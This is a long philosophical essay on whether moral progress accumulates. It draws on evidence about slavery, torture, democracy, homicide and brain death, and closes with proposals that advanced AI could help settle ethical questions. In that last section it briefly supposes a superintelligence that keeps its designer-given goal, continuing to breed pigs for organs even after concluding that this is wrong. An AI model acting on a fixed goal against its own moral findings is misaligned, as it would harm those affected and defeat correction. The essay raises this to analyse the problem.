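A moral gain can also last without one generation passing it on to the next. Children who grow up safe and well fed might work out for themselves, as their parents did, that it is wrong to stab a neighbour. A lasting gain is therefore better evidence of accumulation if it has survived hard times.

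### Slavery in law and in practice

France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. Few other countries have reversed abolition in law. Mauritania, the last to abolish slavery, did so in 1981, and no state now recognises a right to own people. The Nazi and Soviet governments worked prisoners to death without bringing back the slave market. Islamic State did bring it back in 2014, selling captured Yazidi women, but had lost nearly all its territory by 2019. In law, abolition looks like a gain that has accumulated.

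Slavery persists in practice. Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, produced with the International Labour Organization and the International Organization for Migration (IOM), estimates that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, with 27.6 million in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriage. According to IOM's *50 Million People Worldwide in Modern Slavery*, the total had risen by ten million in five years.

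Most of that apparent reversal comes from forced marriage. Freedom Collaborative's *The number of people in modern slavery has increased to 50 million* reports that forced labour rose by 2.7 million, which leaves about 7 million for forced marriage. Forced labour hardly changed as a share of the world's population, rising from 3.4 people in a thousand to about 3.5. The estimates are also rough. No single source was reliable enough, so Walk Free and its partners combined surveys on forced labour in 68 countries, surveys on forced marriage in 75 and case records of trafficking victims.

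Nobody ran such surveys in 1800, so no one can say exactly how 49.6 million compares with the number of people enslaved then. An abolitionist of that time would probably not have counted forced marriages. The modern total is higher partly because people now define slavery more broadly, which is itself a change in moral belief.

### Torture

Law and practice also diverged on torture. The United States ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1994 and left the ban in place after the attacks of September 2001. But in August 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. The department withdrew that opinion in 2004. President Obama limited interrogators to the army's methods in 2009, and Congress wrote that limit into law in 2015.

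Gray is right that the ban on torture gave way almost at once when people were frightened, and no senior official stood trial for breaking it. But without an inherited rule against torture, officials would not have needed lawyers to redefine the word, and their successors would have had no ban to return to. The country started from a higher standard, and within little more than a decade it had restored much of the protection it lost.

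Other governments have regressed. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) find that freedom from torture declined substantially in 33 countries between 2015 and 2025. This was the first time torture was among the twenty indicators that worsened in the most countries. The data come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that draws on ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. A decline counts only if a country's score falls by at least half a point on a scale from 0 to 4, and by more than the margin of error. The declines are too widespread to dismiss, even though experts can only estimate what happens in secret prisons.

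### Democracy

Researchers also use V-Dem's data to class each country as a democracy or an autocracy. By that count, there were 36 democracies in 1975, 95 in 2016 and 87 in 2025. A gain of 59 followed by a loss of 8 looks like accumulation with a modest setback.

Nord and colleagues think it matters more how much democracy the average person enjoys, since advances in small countries do not make up for declines in India or the United States. On their index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, the setback looks much worse when large countries count for more:

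| How the world average is weighted | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 | When the world was last at the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country equally | 0.41 (2012) | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 (2003) | 30% | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 (2000) | over 36% | More than 50 years ago |

A few large countries account for much of the difference. V-Dem classifies India, with 1.4 billion people, as an autocracy, though Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022) notes that another leading dataset still classifies it as a democracy. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, after more than fifty years.

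More countries also used to be moving towards democracy than away from it, but since 2012 the reverse has been true. In 1992, 73 countries were becoming more democratic. In 2025, 18 were, while 44 were becoming less democratic.

The present retreat suggests that democratic gains are not secure once people have made them, but it is less clear that the world is starting over. Our World in Data describes earlier retreats in the 1930s and in the 1960s and 1970s, and after both of them democracy spread further than before. Nord and colleagues, summarising an article by their co-author Staffan Lindberg, call the present retreat worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. Our World in Data comes close to the opposite view, because although about as many democracies broke down in the 1930s as recently, they made up more than half of all democracies at the time, and the average level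 of democracy fell much further. The two accounts differ partly because the world had far fewer democracies to lose in the 1930s. The analysis site Re: Russia notes that Lindberg also finds the present retreat slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent.

Some countries also recover quickly. Ten of the 18 that were becoming more democratic in 2025 were reversing a recent loss, as Brazil and Poland have done. Polish judges who wanted to restore the old rules could remember working under them. New gains seem fragile, since 20 of the 44 declining countries had become more democratic shortly before. Older gains can also be lost. Nord and colleagues judge that American democracy fell to its 1965 level in a single year. A retention share well above zero but below one fits this record better than either extreme.

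### Killing

The longest record of conduct concerns homicide. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, the criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) combined about 390 estimates of homicide rates in premodern Europe, taken from more than ninety publications, with modern statistics from ten countries. He found that the rate fell by a factor of 10 to 50 from the fifteenth century to the twentieth.

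One of his examples shows how historians make such estimates. In 1278, royal judges in London reviewed 145 killings from the previous twenty-five years, or about six a year. If the city had around 40,000 inhabitants, the annual rate was about 15 per 100,000. *Medieval England's murder hot spots revealed in new 'killer map'* (Independent on Saturday, 2025) reports newer estimates by Eisner of 20 to 25 per 100,000 for fourteenth-century London and about 100 for Oxford, where students were among the most frequent killers. London's rate in 2023 was about 1.2.

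In *Hard numbers?* (2021), Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues doubt that anyone can compare homicide rates across centuries. The sources range from coroners' inquests to lists of people banished by German towns. Almost no English records from about 1350 to 1559 are good enough to calculate a rate from. For Amsterdam, the historian Pieter Spierenburg had to decide from descriptions of wounds whether a death was a homicide, an accident or a suicide. Estimates of medieval populations are also highly unreliable.

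These doubts affect the size of the decline more than its direction, at least in London. If the city had 80,000 people in 1278, its homicide rate would have been about 7 per 100,000, still some six times the modern one. Any killings the judges never heard of would raise the medieval rate. Many medieval victims died of wounds that a surgeon could now close, so killings have probably fallen more than stabbings have.

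Most European countries reached their lowest known homicide rates around 1950. Eisner found that rates had trended upwards since then, but they remained far below medieval levels. This pattern supports the view that moral gains in conduct accumulate.

It is harder to say what people inherited. Eisner mentions stronger states, the Protestant Reformation and modern individualism among the proposed causes, but says that scholars devised most of these explanations after seeing the results. Most killers in the medieval English cities escaped punishment, so a young man today who leaves his knife at home because the police would catch him may be better governed than his ancestors without being more moral. But killing by elites fell more than killing by others, and so did fights between men in public places. This suggests that at least some men stopped thinking an insult required a violent response.

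### Pinker and Gray on war

Steven Pinker relied on Eisner's figures in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) and later used a wider range of data to answer an article by Gray in the Guardian. Pinker argues that everyone agrees life is better than death and peace better than war, that researchers can measure these things, and that an increase in them is progress. By the Korean War, he says, the rate of battle deaths was less than a tenth of its Second World War peak, and by the mid-2000s it had fallen another hundredfold. In his view, Gray's list of recent atrocities shows only that violence has not fallen to zero.

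Gray points out that the superpowers fought through proxies during the Cold War. Pinker answers that civil wars kill far fewer people than wars between great powers, and contrasts the 8.5 million battle deaths of the First World War with 5,000 in eastern Ukraine. That comparison is weaker now, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has killed many times the 5,000 he cited.

Pinker's claim about war also has a statistical weakness. A few enormous wars account for most battle deaths, so a period without one looks peaceful whether or not the risk of war has changed. If wars between great powers broke out at random, once every fifty years on average, the chance of going seventy years without one would be about one in four. In 2018 Aaron Clauset tested whether chance could explain the long peace since 1945, using data on wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the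 peace would not be unusual if the underlying risk of war had stayed the same, and that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

Pinker accepts that wars occur at random, though he adds that their probability can change. He accuses Gray of thinking that a major war is due, and cites this randomness against him. Pinker is right that a random event is never due, but chance could also explain much of the peace.

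Pinker and Gray also address different questions. Some of Pinker's evidence, such as the growing share of children who survive infancy, owes a great deal to medicine, and Gray never denied that medical knowledge accumulates. Gray also accepts that moral advances happen but says they do not last, and a trend that is still improving cannot by itself disprove that. Pinker has better evidence in the abolition of human sacrifice, chattel slavery and public execution by torture. These practices have stayed abolished in most of the world for generations, in some places through two world wars.

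### Whether people are becoming less decent

Most people would say that ordinary decency has declined. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions, put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019, about whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 percent of the questions, a majority said it had got worse, and people were no more likely to say so in recent surveys than in early ones. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results. Americans made exceptions, with 59 percent saying that the treatment of African Americans had improved.

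Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at 107 survey questions about current conduct, such as whether respondents had been mugged in the past year or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. About 4.5 million people answered these questions between 1965 and 2020, and their answers barely changed. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation. In another study, 387 Americans rated how kind and honest people had been at various dates, and on average they placed the start of the decline around their own birth. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly about the bad behaviour of strangers today, while their memories of past bad behaviour fade.

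Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* objects that only one of the series on conduct goes back to the 1960s and most cover only 2000 to 2015. It also suggests that the statistics may hide real changes. The share of Americans who consider other people trustworthy fell from about 45 to 30 percent over about fifty years, yet Mastroianni and Gilbert classed the change as negligible.

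The survey year can explain less than one percent of the variation in answers even when the share of people who trust others has fallen by a third. If that share falls steadily from 45 to 30 percent, it averages 37.5 percent, and the total variance of the answers is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. The fall contributes only 0.15² / 12, or about 0.0019, which is 0.8 percent of the total.

Astral Codex Ten also notes that none of the questions about conduct concerned sex, religion, drugs or patriotism. Someone born in 1940 learned that good people go to church, and has since seen church membership in America fall from 75 to 50 percent. By the standards of his childhood, morality has declined. Judging by childhood standards would explain equally well why people say the decline began when they were born.

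Mastroianni and Gilbert have weakened one argument for pessimism, because people seem to report a decline whether or not there is one. They have not shown that conduct has stayed the same in every respect, let alone that it has improved. If everyday kindness has stayed level, that would be consistent with Kierkegaard's view, since each generation might learn kindness from the beginning and get about as far as the last. It would also be consistent with a society that keeps most of what it inherits but can improve no further, so it favours neither side.

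### How opinion changes

Moral opinion on particular questions has changed a great deal. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) note in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* that over 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, dropped the question.

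Adults may have changed their minds, or the change may have come through cohort replacement, as older people died and younger people with other views took their place. Kiley and Vaisey compare two models of how a person answers the same question year after year:

answer now = last answer + new influences

answer now = settled disposition + passing influences

Suppose a man says in 2006 that a working mother cannot be as close to her children as one who stays at home, and in 2008 he says she can. If he has changed his mind, his 2010 answer should be closer to his 2008 answer than to his 2006 one. If he has a settled disposition and his answers merely vary around it, his 2010 answer should be equally close to both.

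Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 of the survey's questions, which the same people answered several times between 2006 and 2014. The results varied but on the whole fitted settled dispositions better. Most apparent changes of mind were temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults, on prominent issues, and in public behaviour such as going to church.

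These panels followed people for only a few years, which may be too short to catch slow changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and points to growing evidence that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* traces the disagreement to researchers' habit of asking whether people change rather than how much. Most adults probably keep most of their views, but researchers dispute how large the exceptions are.

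### Why cohort replacement cuts both ways

Cohort replacement, the change in public opinion as younger people replace older ones, is hard to reconcile with the claim that every generation starts over. Few Americans who turned twenty in 2000 had needed persuading that interracial marriage should be legal. They started out accepting what many of their grandparents never did. If they had simply adopted their parents' views, opinion would have stayed the same as older people died, but they had also learned from schools, friends and the law.

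But people keep bad lessons as faithfully as good ones, so the process does not favour better views. In 2015, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that, half a century or more after the war, Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still much more anti-Semitic than Germans born earlier or later. Those children had learned worse views than their parents had at the same age, and many of them never gave those views up, though the Germans born after them started with better ones.

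A loss of this kind would appear slowly in opinion polls. Suppose that 90 percent of adults hold some sound moral belief, that adult life lasts sixty years, and that from now on only half of new adults hold it. If nobody changes their mind, support will be 83 percent after ten years, 70 percent after thirty, and 50 percent after sixty. Getting back to 90 percent would take another sixty years, even if schools by then taught the belief as well as they ever had. But most voters would still hold the belief for nearly all of the decline, and they could change what the schools teach if they noticed in time.

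## How technology changes morality, and whether power outruns judgement

One set of adults takes about sixty years to replace another, but less than three years passed between the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in December 1942, and the bombing of Hiroshima. If moral opinion changes mainly because younger generations replace older ones, people may have to decide how to use a new technology long before anyone has grown up with it. Inventions also change what people can do to one another, and sometimes what they think is permissible, so the asymmetry claim is wrong to compare material and moral progress as if they were separate.

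### Power without training

After the Second World War, the Italian-born German priest and philosopher Romano Guardini argued in *Power and Responsibility* (excerpted in Oasis' *Power as Obedience*) that modern people use ever more power but prefer to call it utility, welfare or progress. Because they do not admit that they are ruling, he argued, they never develop an ethics of ruling. His example was the anonymous business corporation.

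Guardini also writes that "History starts anew with every man", which sounds like Benedict XVI on new beginnings. He means it as encouragement, because he thinks Christ made a beginning that anyone can return to at any time. He also thinks judgement can catch up with power. *The question of technology as power in Romano Guardini* quotes his remark that technology is ethically "still in its adolescent stage" and that it is time for it to mature.

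Pope Paul VI was one of several popes who took up the theme. In a speech published as *Visit of Pope Paul VI to the FAO on the 25th Anniversary* (1970), he told the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that people had needed millennia to master nature and must now learn to control that mastery. He feared nuclear war and the pollution of air and sea, and warned that scientific and economic progress would eventually harm people unless moral and social progress accompanied it. But he also treated the FAO as evidence of moral progress, saying that never before had so many peoples sent representatives whose only mission was to help others live.

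In paragraph 22 of *Spe Salvi*, Benedict XVI quotes Adorno's view that progress, seen accurately, leads from the sling to the atom bomb. He concludes that technical progress without matching ethical growth is a threat, and in paragraph 23 he describes an imbalance between people's material capacity and the lack of judgement in their hearts. His remedy is to open reason to faith. His demand for matching growth is hard to reconcile with his argument in paragraph 24 that moral gains do not accumulate as inventions do. Even if one generation becomes wise enough for the power it has, later generations will have more power and no guarantee of the same wisdom.

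Pope Francis put the charge more bluntly in *Laudato Si'* (2015), writing that human responsibility, values and conscience had not developed alongside technology. Taken literally, that is hard to believe of a period that produced the Refugee Convention and ended legal slavery. Leo XIV quotes both Guardini and Paul VI in paragraphs 93 and 94 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, and warns that people may come to have more without being more. But in paragraph 106 he says only that awareness, norms, safeguards and institutions often develop more slowly than technology. This claim about speed explains why he sometimes recommends adopting AI more slowly, since waiting would achieve little if the necessary judgement were never going to develop.

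### What would measure the gap

Nobody can subtract judgement from power, because they have no common unit. It is possible, though, to compare how fast each changes. The expected harm from a technology is roughly

chance of misuse × damage if misused

If a new weapon is ten times as destructive as the old one and people are half as likely to use it, the expected harm is five times as great, even though people have become more careful. By this measure, power outruns judgement whenever the damage grows by a larger factor than the chance of misuse shrinks.

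People can count the harm from everyday technologies. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to little more than one in recent years. Better cars, roads and surgery account for much of the decline, but so do laws against drunk driving and the habit of wearing a seat belt.

Counting is much less informative about nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since August 1945, but this, like the long peace between the great powers, could be partly due to luck.

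### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named society's slow response to new technology "cultural lag". According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he argued that people invent by combining things they already have, so the more they have, the more combinations they can try, and the stock of inventions tends to grow exponentially. Laws and institutions, in his theory, adjust to the new conditions only after a delay.

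One of Ogburn's examples is compensation for industrial accidents. Factory machinery was injuring American workers long before most states made employers insure them, between 1911 and 1920. Germany had such a scheme in 1884, so ignorance does not explain the delay. Ogburn pointed out that only one class needed this reform but the whole society had to enact it, and that many reforms of this kind cost wealthier people money.

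Societies can respond slowly to new technology and still accumulate moral knowledge, as long as each remedy lasts and helps with the next problem rather than being lost and reinvented. *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's book, says that compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws ended many of the troubles industrialisation had brought to families. Rich countries still have all three a century later, so these cases look like delay rather than a failure to accumulate.

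Delay can still be dangerous. If people's power doubled every twenty years and good laws for each technology always arrived twenty years after it, the laws at any moment would be adequate to only half the power people had, even though every technology got its laws and nobody forgot any of them. A late remedy also cannot undo irreversible harm. Although compensation laws helped workers who were injured after they passed, a treaty signed after a nuclear war would not restore the destroyed cities.

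According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics soundly attacked cultural lag as subjective, but it survived for a time because it let social scientists look impartial while they took sides. Ogburn himself saw part of the difficulty. An existing arrangement appears to lag as soon as somebody thinks of a better one, and not every proposed reform is an improvement. In 1907 Indiana passed the first law for the compulsory sterilisation of people it considered unfit, and about thirty other states followed, relying on what many biologists then taught. Anyone who measured lag by how quickly states acted on new science would have considered the states that refused to pass such laws backward.

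### How tools change moral beliefs

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) examine how technology alters moral beliefs and practices. They find that it affects how people make moral decisions, relate to one another and perceive situations. Talk of a lag suggests that technology moves first and morality follows it in the right direction, but Danaher and Sætra do not assume this.

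Technology affects decisions partly by adding options. Before surgeons began using ether in 1846, operating on a conscious patient was often the best that anyone could do. Once surgeons had ether, the same operation without it was cruel. Technology also changes the consequences of a choice. The contraceptive pill made sex outside marriage much less likely to lead to pregnancy, and far fewer people condemned such sex in the following decades, although the pill was hardly the only reason.

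New ways of keeping in touch change what people owe each other. An emigrant in 1850 could be a devoted son if he wrote to his mother twice a year, but a man who has a mobile phone and calls his mother that rarely probably is not. Ultrasound changes perception by letting parents see a fetus months before birth, and some start to think of it as their child.

Only some of these changes add to ethical knowledge. The surgeon and the emigrant's descendant apply old principles, against causing needless pain and against neglecting one's parents, to new circumstances. When technology leads people to adopt a different principle, the new principle is not necessarily better.

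Larger shifts show the same uncertainty. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Steinert and colleagues use four historical episodes to study technomoral revolutions, in which technology contributes to a radical change in a whole group's morality. They find several mechanisms and some general patterns. A technology can unsettle a moral system or help to keep it in place, and it can make something morally important easier or harder to see. For example, shoppers who buy sliced bacon don't hear the pig die, as a family that raised its own pig did.

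A technology can influence moral beliefs for generations after families stop using it, as the plough did. Ploughing takes a good deal of upper-body strength, so in societies that adopted the plough, men tended to work the fields and women to work at home. In 2013 the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs hold less egalitarian views about the sexes today, even among the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, few of whom can have used a plough.

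*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that the moral effect of a technology depends on the concepts people use to make sense of it. One of its examples is brain death, a concept doctors needed only after they could keep a patient breathing by machine.

### The ventilator and the definition of death

For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of one another. The heart has its own pacemaker and can beat without the brain as long as it gets oxygen, but breathing depends on signals from the brain stem. When the brain stem failed, the patient stopped breathing and the heart soon stopped too. A doctor who found no pulse therefore did not have to decide which of these losses counted as death.

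During the 1952 polio epidemic in Copenhagen, the anaesthetist Bjørn Ibsen saved many paralysed patients by having students pump air into their lungs by hand. About 1,500 students worked in shifts for months, and ventilators later replaced them. Most of the polio patients had healthy brains, but doctors also put people with severe brain injuries on ventilators, and some of these patients' hearts kept beating after their brains had stopped working. The French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 such patients in 1959 and called their condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

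Doctors wanted to know whether they could turn off a patient's ventilator. Pius XII had already told anaesthetists in 1957 that they could, even if the patient's circulation would then stop. He relied on the old Catholic principle that nobody has to prolong life by extraordinary means. But he left it to doctors to say when an unconscious patient had died.

Transplant surgery made that second question urgent. A surgeon may take a heart only from a dead donor, but a heart deteriorates quickly once blood stops flowing through it. Christiaan Barnard transplanted the first human heart in December 1967. In August 1968 a Harvard committee led by another anaesthetist, Henry Beecher, proposed that doctors treat patients as dead once their brains have permanently stopped functioning.

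Under the committee's criteria, a patient in this condition does not respond even to pain, has no reflexes, and makes no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity helps confirm the diagnosis. Doctors must also rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can imitate the condition, and repeat the tests at least a day later. The committee said openly that it wanted a new definition because these patients were a burden to their families and to hospitals that needed the beds, and because the old definition could lead to disputes over organs for transplant.

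Kansas wrote a version of brain death into law in 1970. In 1981 a presidential commission recommended a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, under which a person is dead once they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. Every American state now accepts death by neurological criteria in some form. Japan did not accept it until 1997, and at first only for patients who had agreed to donate their organs. The American model law came 29 years after Ibsen treated his patients.

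Much of this came from older ethics. Doctors still believed that they must not kill one patient to save another, and that they had no duty to treat the dead. The committee also advised that doctors involved in a transplant should not declare the donor dead, to avoid the kind of conflict of interest that keeps a judge from trying a relative's case.

People had to decide anew which loss counted as death. Two doctors could agree on every fact about a patient's heart and brain and still disagree about whether he was alive. This is awkward for Buckle's view that people only apply old moral principles to new facts, because the principle against taking organs from the living could not be applied until somebody decided who was living. The committee's definition determined whether a surgeon who removed a beating heart was only saving a life or also taking one, and the committee defended it partly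 by its consequences for patients and families. Both points count against a reply Buckle could make, that the committee had merely defined a word.

Some people have never accepted that brain death is death. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead after her brain stopped functioning. Her family disagreed and moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject neurological criteria for death on religious grounds. She stayed on a ventilator there until June 2018, and her death certificates from the two states are dated more than four years apart.

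The brain-death definition also faces scientific difficulties. A common argument for it was that a body cannot hold together for long without a working brain. But in 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected about 175 cases in which the body had survived for at least a week, and in one case for more than fourteen years. The model law also requires the loss of all functions of the entire brain, yet some patients who meet the standard tests still regulate certain hormones through the hypothalamus, a part of the brain. A committee that set out to revise the law suspended its work in 2023 because its members could not agree. Doctors today can use the tests and the statute without repeating the work of 1968, but they also inherit these disagreements.

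### When questions multiply

The ventilator alone raised the question of when to stop treatment. Combined with transplant surgery, it also forced people to decide when a patient is dead. Ogburn's explanation of why inventions multiply, that existing ones can be combined, therefore applies to moral questions too. Ten technologies can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Even if most pairs raise no moral problem, the number that do may grow faster than the number of technologies.

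Ethical knowledge could accumulate without loss and still answer a shrinking share of the moral questions people face. Suppose technology raises ten new moral questions in the first generation, and the number of new questions grows by ten percent each generation. If people settle ten questions per generation and never forget an answer, they will have settled 100 of 159 questions (63 percent) after ten generations and 200 of 573 (35 percent) after twenty.

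Whether moral judgement keeps up with technology depends on how many cases each moral answer covers. The rule that doctors need a patient's informed consent already covers treatments not yet invented, so one answer can settle many questions in advance. Money or new technology can also remove a question. In the early 1960s a committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would receive dialysis, and so which would live, but that choice largely disappeared after Congress agreed in 1972 to pay for nearly everyone's treatment. Surgeons began transplanting pig kidneys into living patients in 2024, and if the operation becomes routine, hospitals may depend less on human donors and on the legal definition of death. People will then have to decide whether it is acceptable to breed pigs for their organs.

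## The case that advanced AI could settle ethical questions

Some philosophers and AI researchers hope AI could help people with ethical questions, such as whether to breed pigs for their organs. The boldest hope is that an AI would discover the right answer, much as it might prove a theorem. Others hope AI could work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, or help humanity take its time before making irreversible choices. The most modest proposal is an AI adviser that would show a patient what her own values imply about accepting a pig's kidney.

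These hopes for AI address different reasons why ethical knowledge might fail to accumulate. People forget what earlier generations learned, and few spend much time on moral inquiry. Self-interest biases their judgement, many of their views are inconsistent, and the most experienced people die.

In the counting device, if a society with a retention share of 0.9 used AI to make a hundred times as many discoveries, its limit would rise from 100 units to 10,000. If AI also kept every discovery in use, there would be no limit. But discoveries that exist only in an AI's memory count as stored rather than held knowledge.

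### Discovering moral truths

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He argues that it would be better than people at ethics, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". If moral questions have correct answers that can be found through reasoning and evidence, a superintelligence could answer them more accurately than people could, and people could leave many investigations and decisions to it.

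Such answers exist if moral realism is true and reasoning can find them. They might also exist if Singer is right that any rational being could reach the same moral conclusion. If neither view is right, a superintelligence could still work out how much the pigs suffer and how many patients their kidneys would save, but it might find no further fact about whether the breeding is wrong.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares moral truths with mathematical theorems, which humans, AIs and extraterrestrials will all accept if the proofs are correct. If moral truths are real in the same sense, she thinks there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about them. She does not claim that agreement is certain, because moral truths could be real without anyone knowing what they are or how to find them.

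She also observes, as Benedict XVI did about people, that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it. Bostrom's account of motives raises the same difficulty for machines. He writes that designers choose a superintelligence's original goals, and that a superintelligence with a clearly defined top goal would have no reason to give it up. A superintelligence that a company had built to maximise the supply of organs might correctly conclude that breeding pigs for their organs was wrong, and still continue to breed them.

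If this hope is right, advanced AI would help mainly by ending the shortage of moral inquiry. It could also prevent the loss of experience through death. When a doctor who has spent forty years giving patients bad news dies, much of her judgement is lost, however well she taught her students. Bostrom points out that copying an artificial mind costs almost nothing once the hardware exists. If an AI acquired the doctor's judgement, engineers could copy it exactly, whereas in Henrich's model most learners fall short of the person they imitate. Bostrom also thinks artificial minds may avoid some human biases, though they may make mistakes that even the most hapless human would not.

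### What people would want if they knew more

Bostrom suggests that people who are unsure how to evaluate an outcome could ask a superintelligence how they would have evaluated it after thinking carefully about it for a very long time. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made a similar idea the goal of the whole system. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his volition, box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts.

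Moral cases require more extrapolation. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred hated Steve less, the thought of killing Steve would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

The AI would work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. A strong and consistent wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he was unsure whether to build that rule in from the start.

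The plan does not depend on moral realism. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover. But if some moral argument would convince anyone who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolated people would accept it, and the AI would act on it.

This would mostly remove obstacles in people's thinking. The extrapolated people would have time to inquire, their hatreds would mislead them less, and they would notice when their wishes conflicted. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to project humanity's moral growth far enough ahead to find practices that seem normal today but that later generations will condemn as people now condemn slavery, perhaps including keeping chimpanzees in cages. People would in effect learn from their descendants without waiting sixty years for one generation of adults to replace another.

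The AI would begin with the wishes of living humans, so the pigs would have no say at first. Those humans' extrapolated wishes would decide whether other animals should count in later rounds. If people would come to care about pigs once they understood them, the pigs would benefit, but nothing else in the plan protects them.

It is also hard to say when an extrapolated person stops being the same person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical simulation. If education can change people's goals that much, the educated man's wishes may not be what the hunter wanted all along. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the harder it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, the less the AI should do to promote it.

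Yudkowsky's later example of the random walk raises another problem, since Subhan could ask why the end of the extrapolation is better than the beginning and not just later. Yudkowsky can reply that the AI follows people's present wish to become better. But he admits that different reasonable ways of defining the extrapolation might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He was tentative about the whole plan and wrote that he might scrap it in 2005.

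### A long reflection

Actual people could also do the thinking themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Australian philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, then take as long as it needs to work out what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. He calls this second stage the long reflection. His order fits the account of Buchanan and Powell, who expect people to care widely about outsiders only when they feel safe.

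The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped to develop the idea, now works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He and Ord both want to avoid value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that it is very unlikely to be corrected later. In the counting device, lock-in means that r is 1 and d is 0. People keep what they know but cannot add to it or correct it. If the European governments of 1750 had locked in their values, slavery would probably still be legal.

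In an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against aiming at any particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses may make unnoticed errors permanent. In another interview, for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like. He therefore wants humanity to aim for an intermediate state he calls viatopia, where the risk of catastrophe is very low and people with many different moral views can flourish and keep their options open.

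AI could shorten the reflection by finding relevant facts, objections and forgotten arguments. This would mainly remove the shortage of inquiry and, through good records, some of the forgetting. But *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 essay by Stefan Torges published by Forethought, is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." Aristotle made much the same distinction when he said that a boy can learn geometry but not practical wisdom. An AI might take a few minutes to summarise every argument about breeding pigs for organs, but someone who has never looked after an animal or a dying relative might still need years to appreciate what the arguments are about.

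Even with plenty of time, people might not reach the right conclusions. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) starts from the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. People could still reach one of these futures by aiming for it, just as engineers managed to build aircraft even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. For humanity to aim at the best future, most people would have to converge on a moral view, the view would have to be accurate, and it would have to motivate them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely. If the three conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be one in eight.

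A minority who cared about doing good might be able to bargain with everyone else for most of what they wanted. For example, a group that cared about pigs might pay hospitals to get organs from another source instead of pigs. But bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats, such as threatening to breed more pigs unless the group pays them not to, and such extortion could cancel the gains.

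A long reflection does not require moral realism, but how it might go wrong depends on whether realism is true. Realists should worry that everyone will converge on a mistake. If there are no independent moral truths, different groups may each reflect carefully and reach different conclusions, with no fact to determine which of them should change its view.

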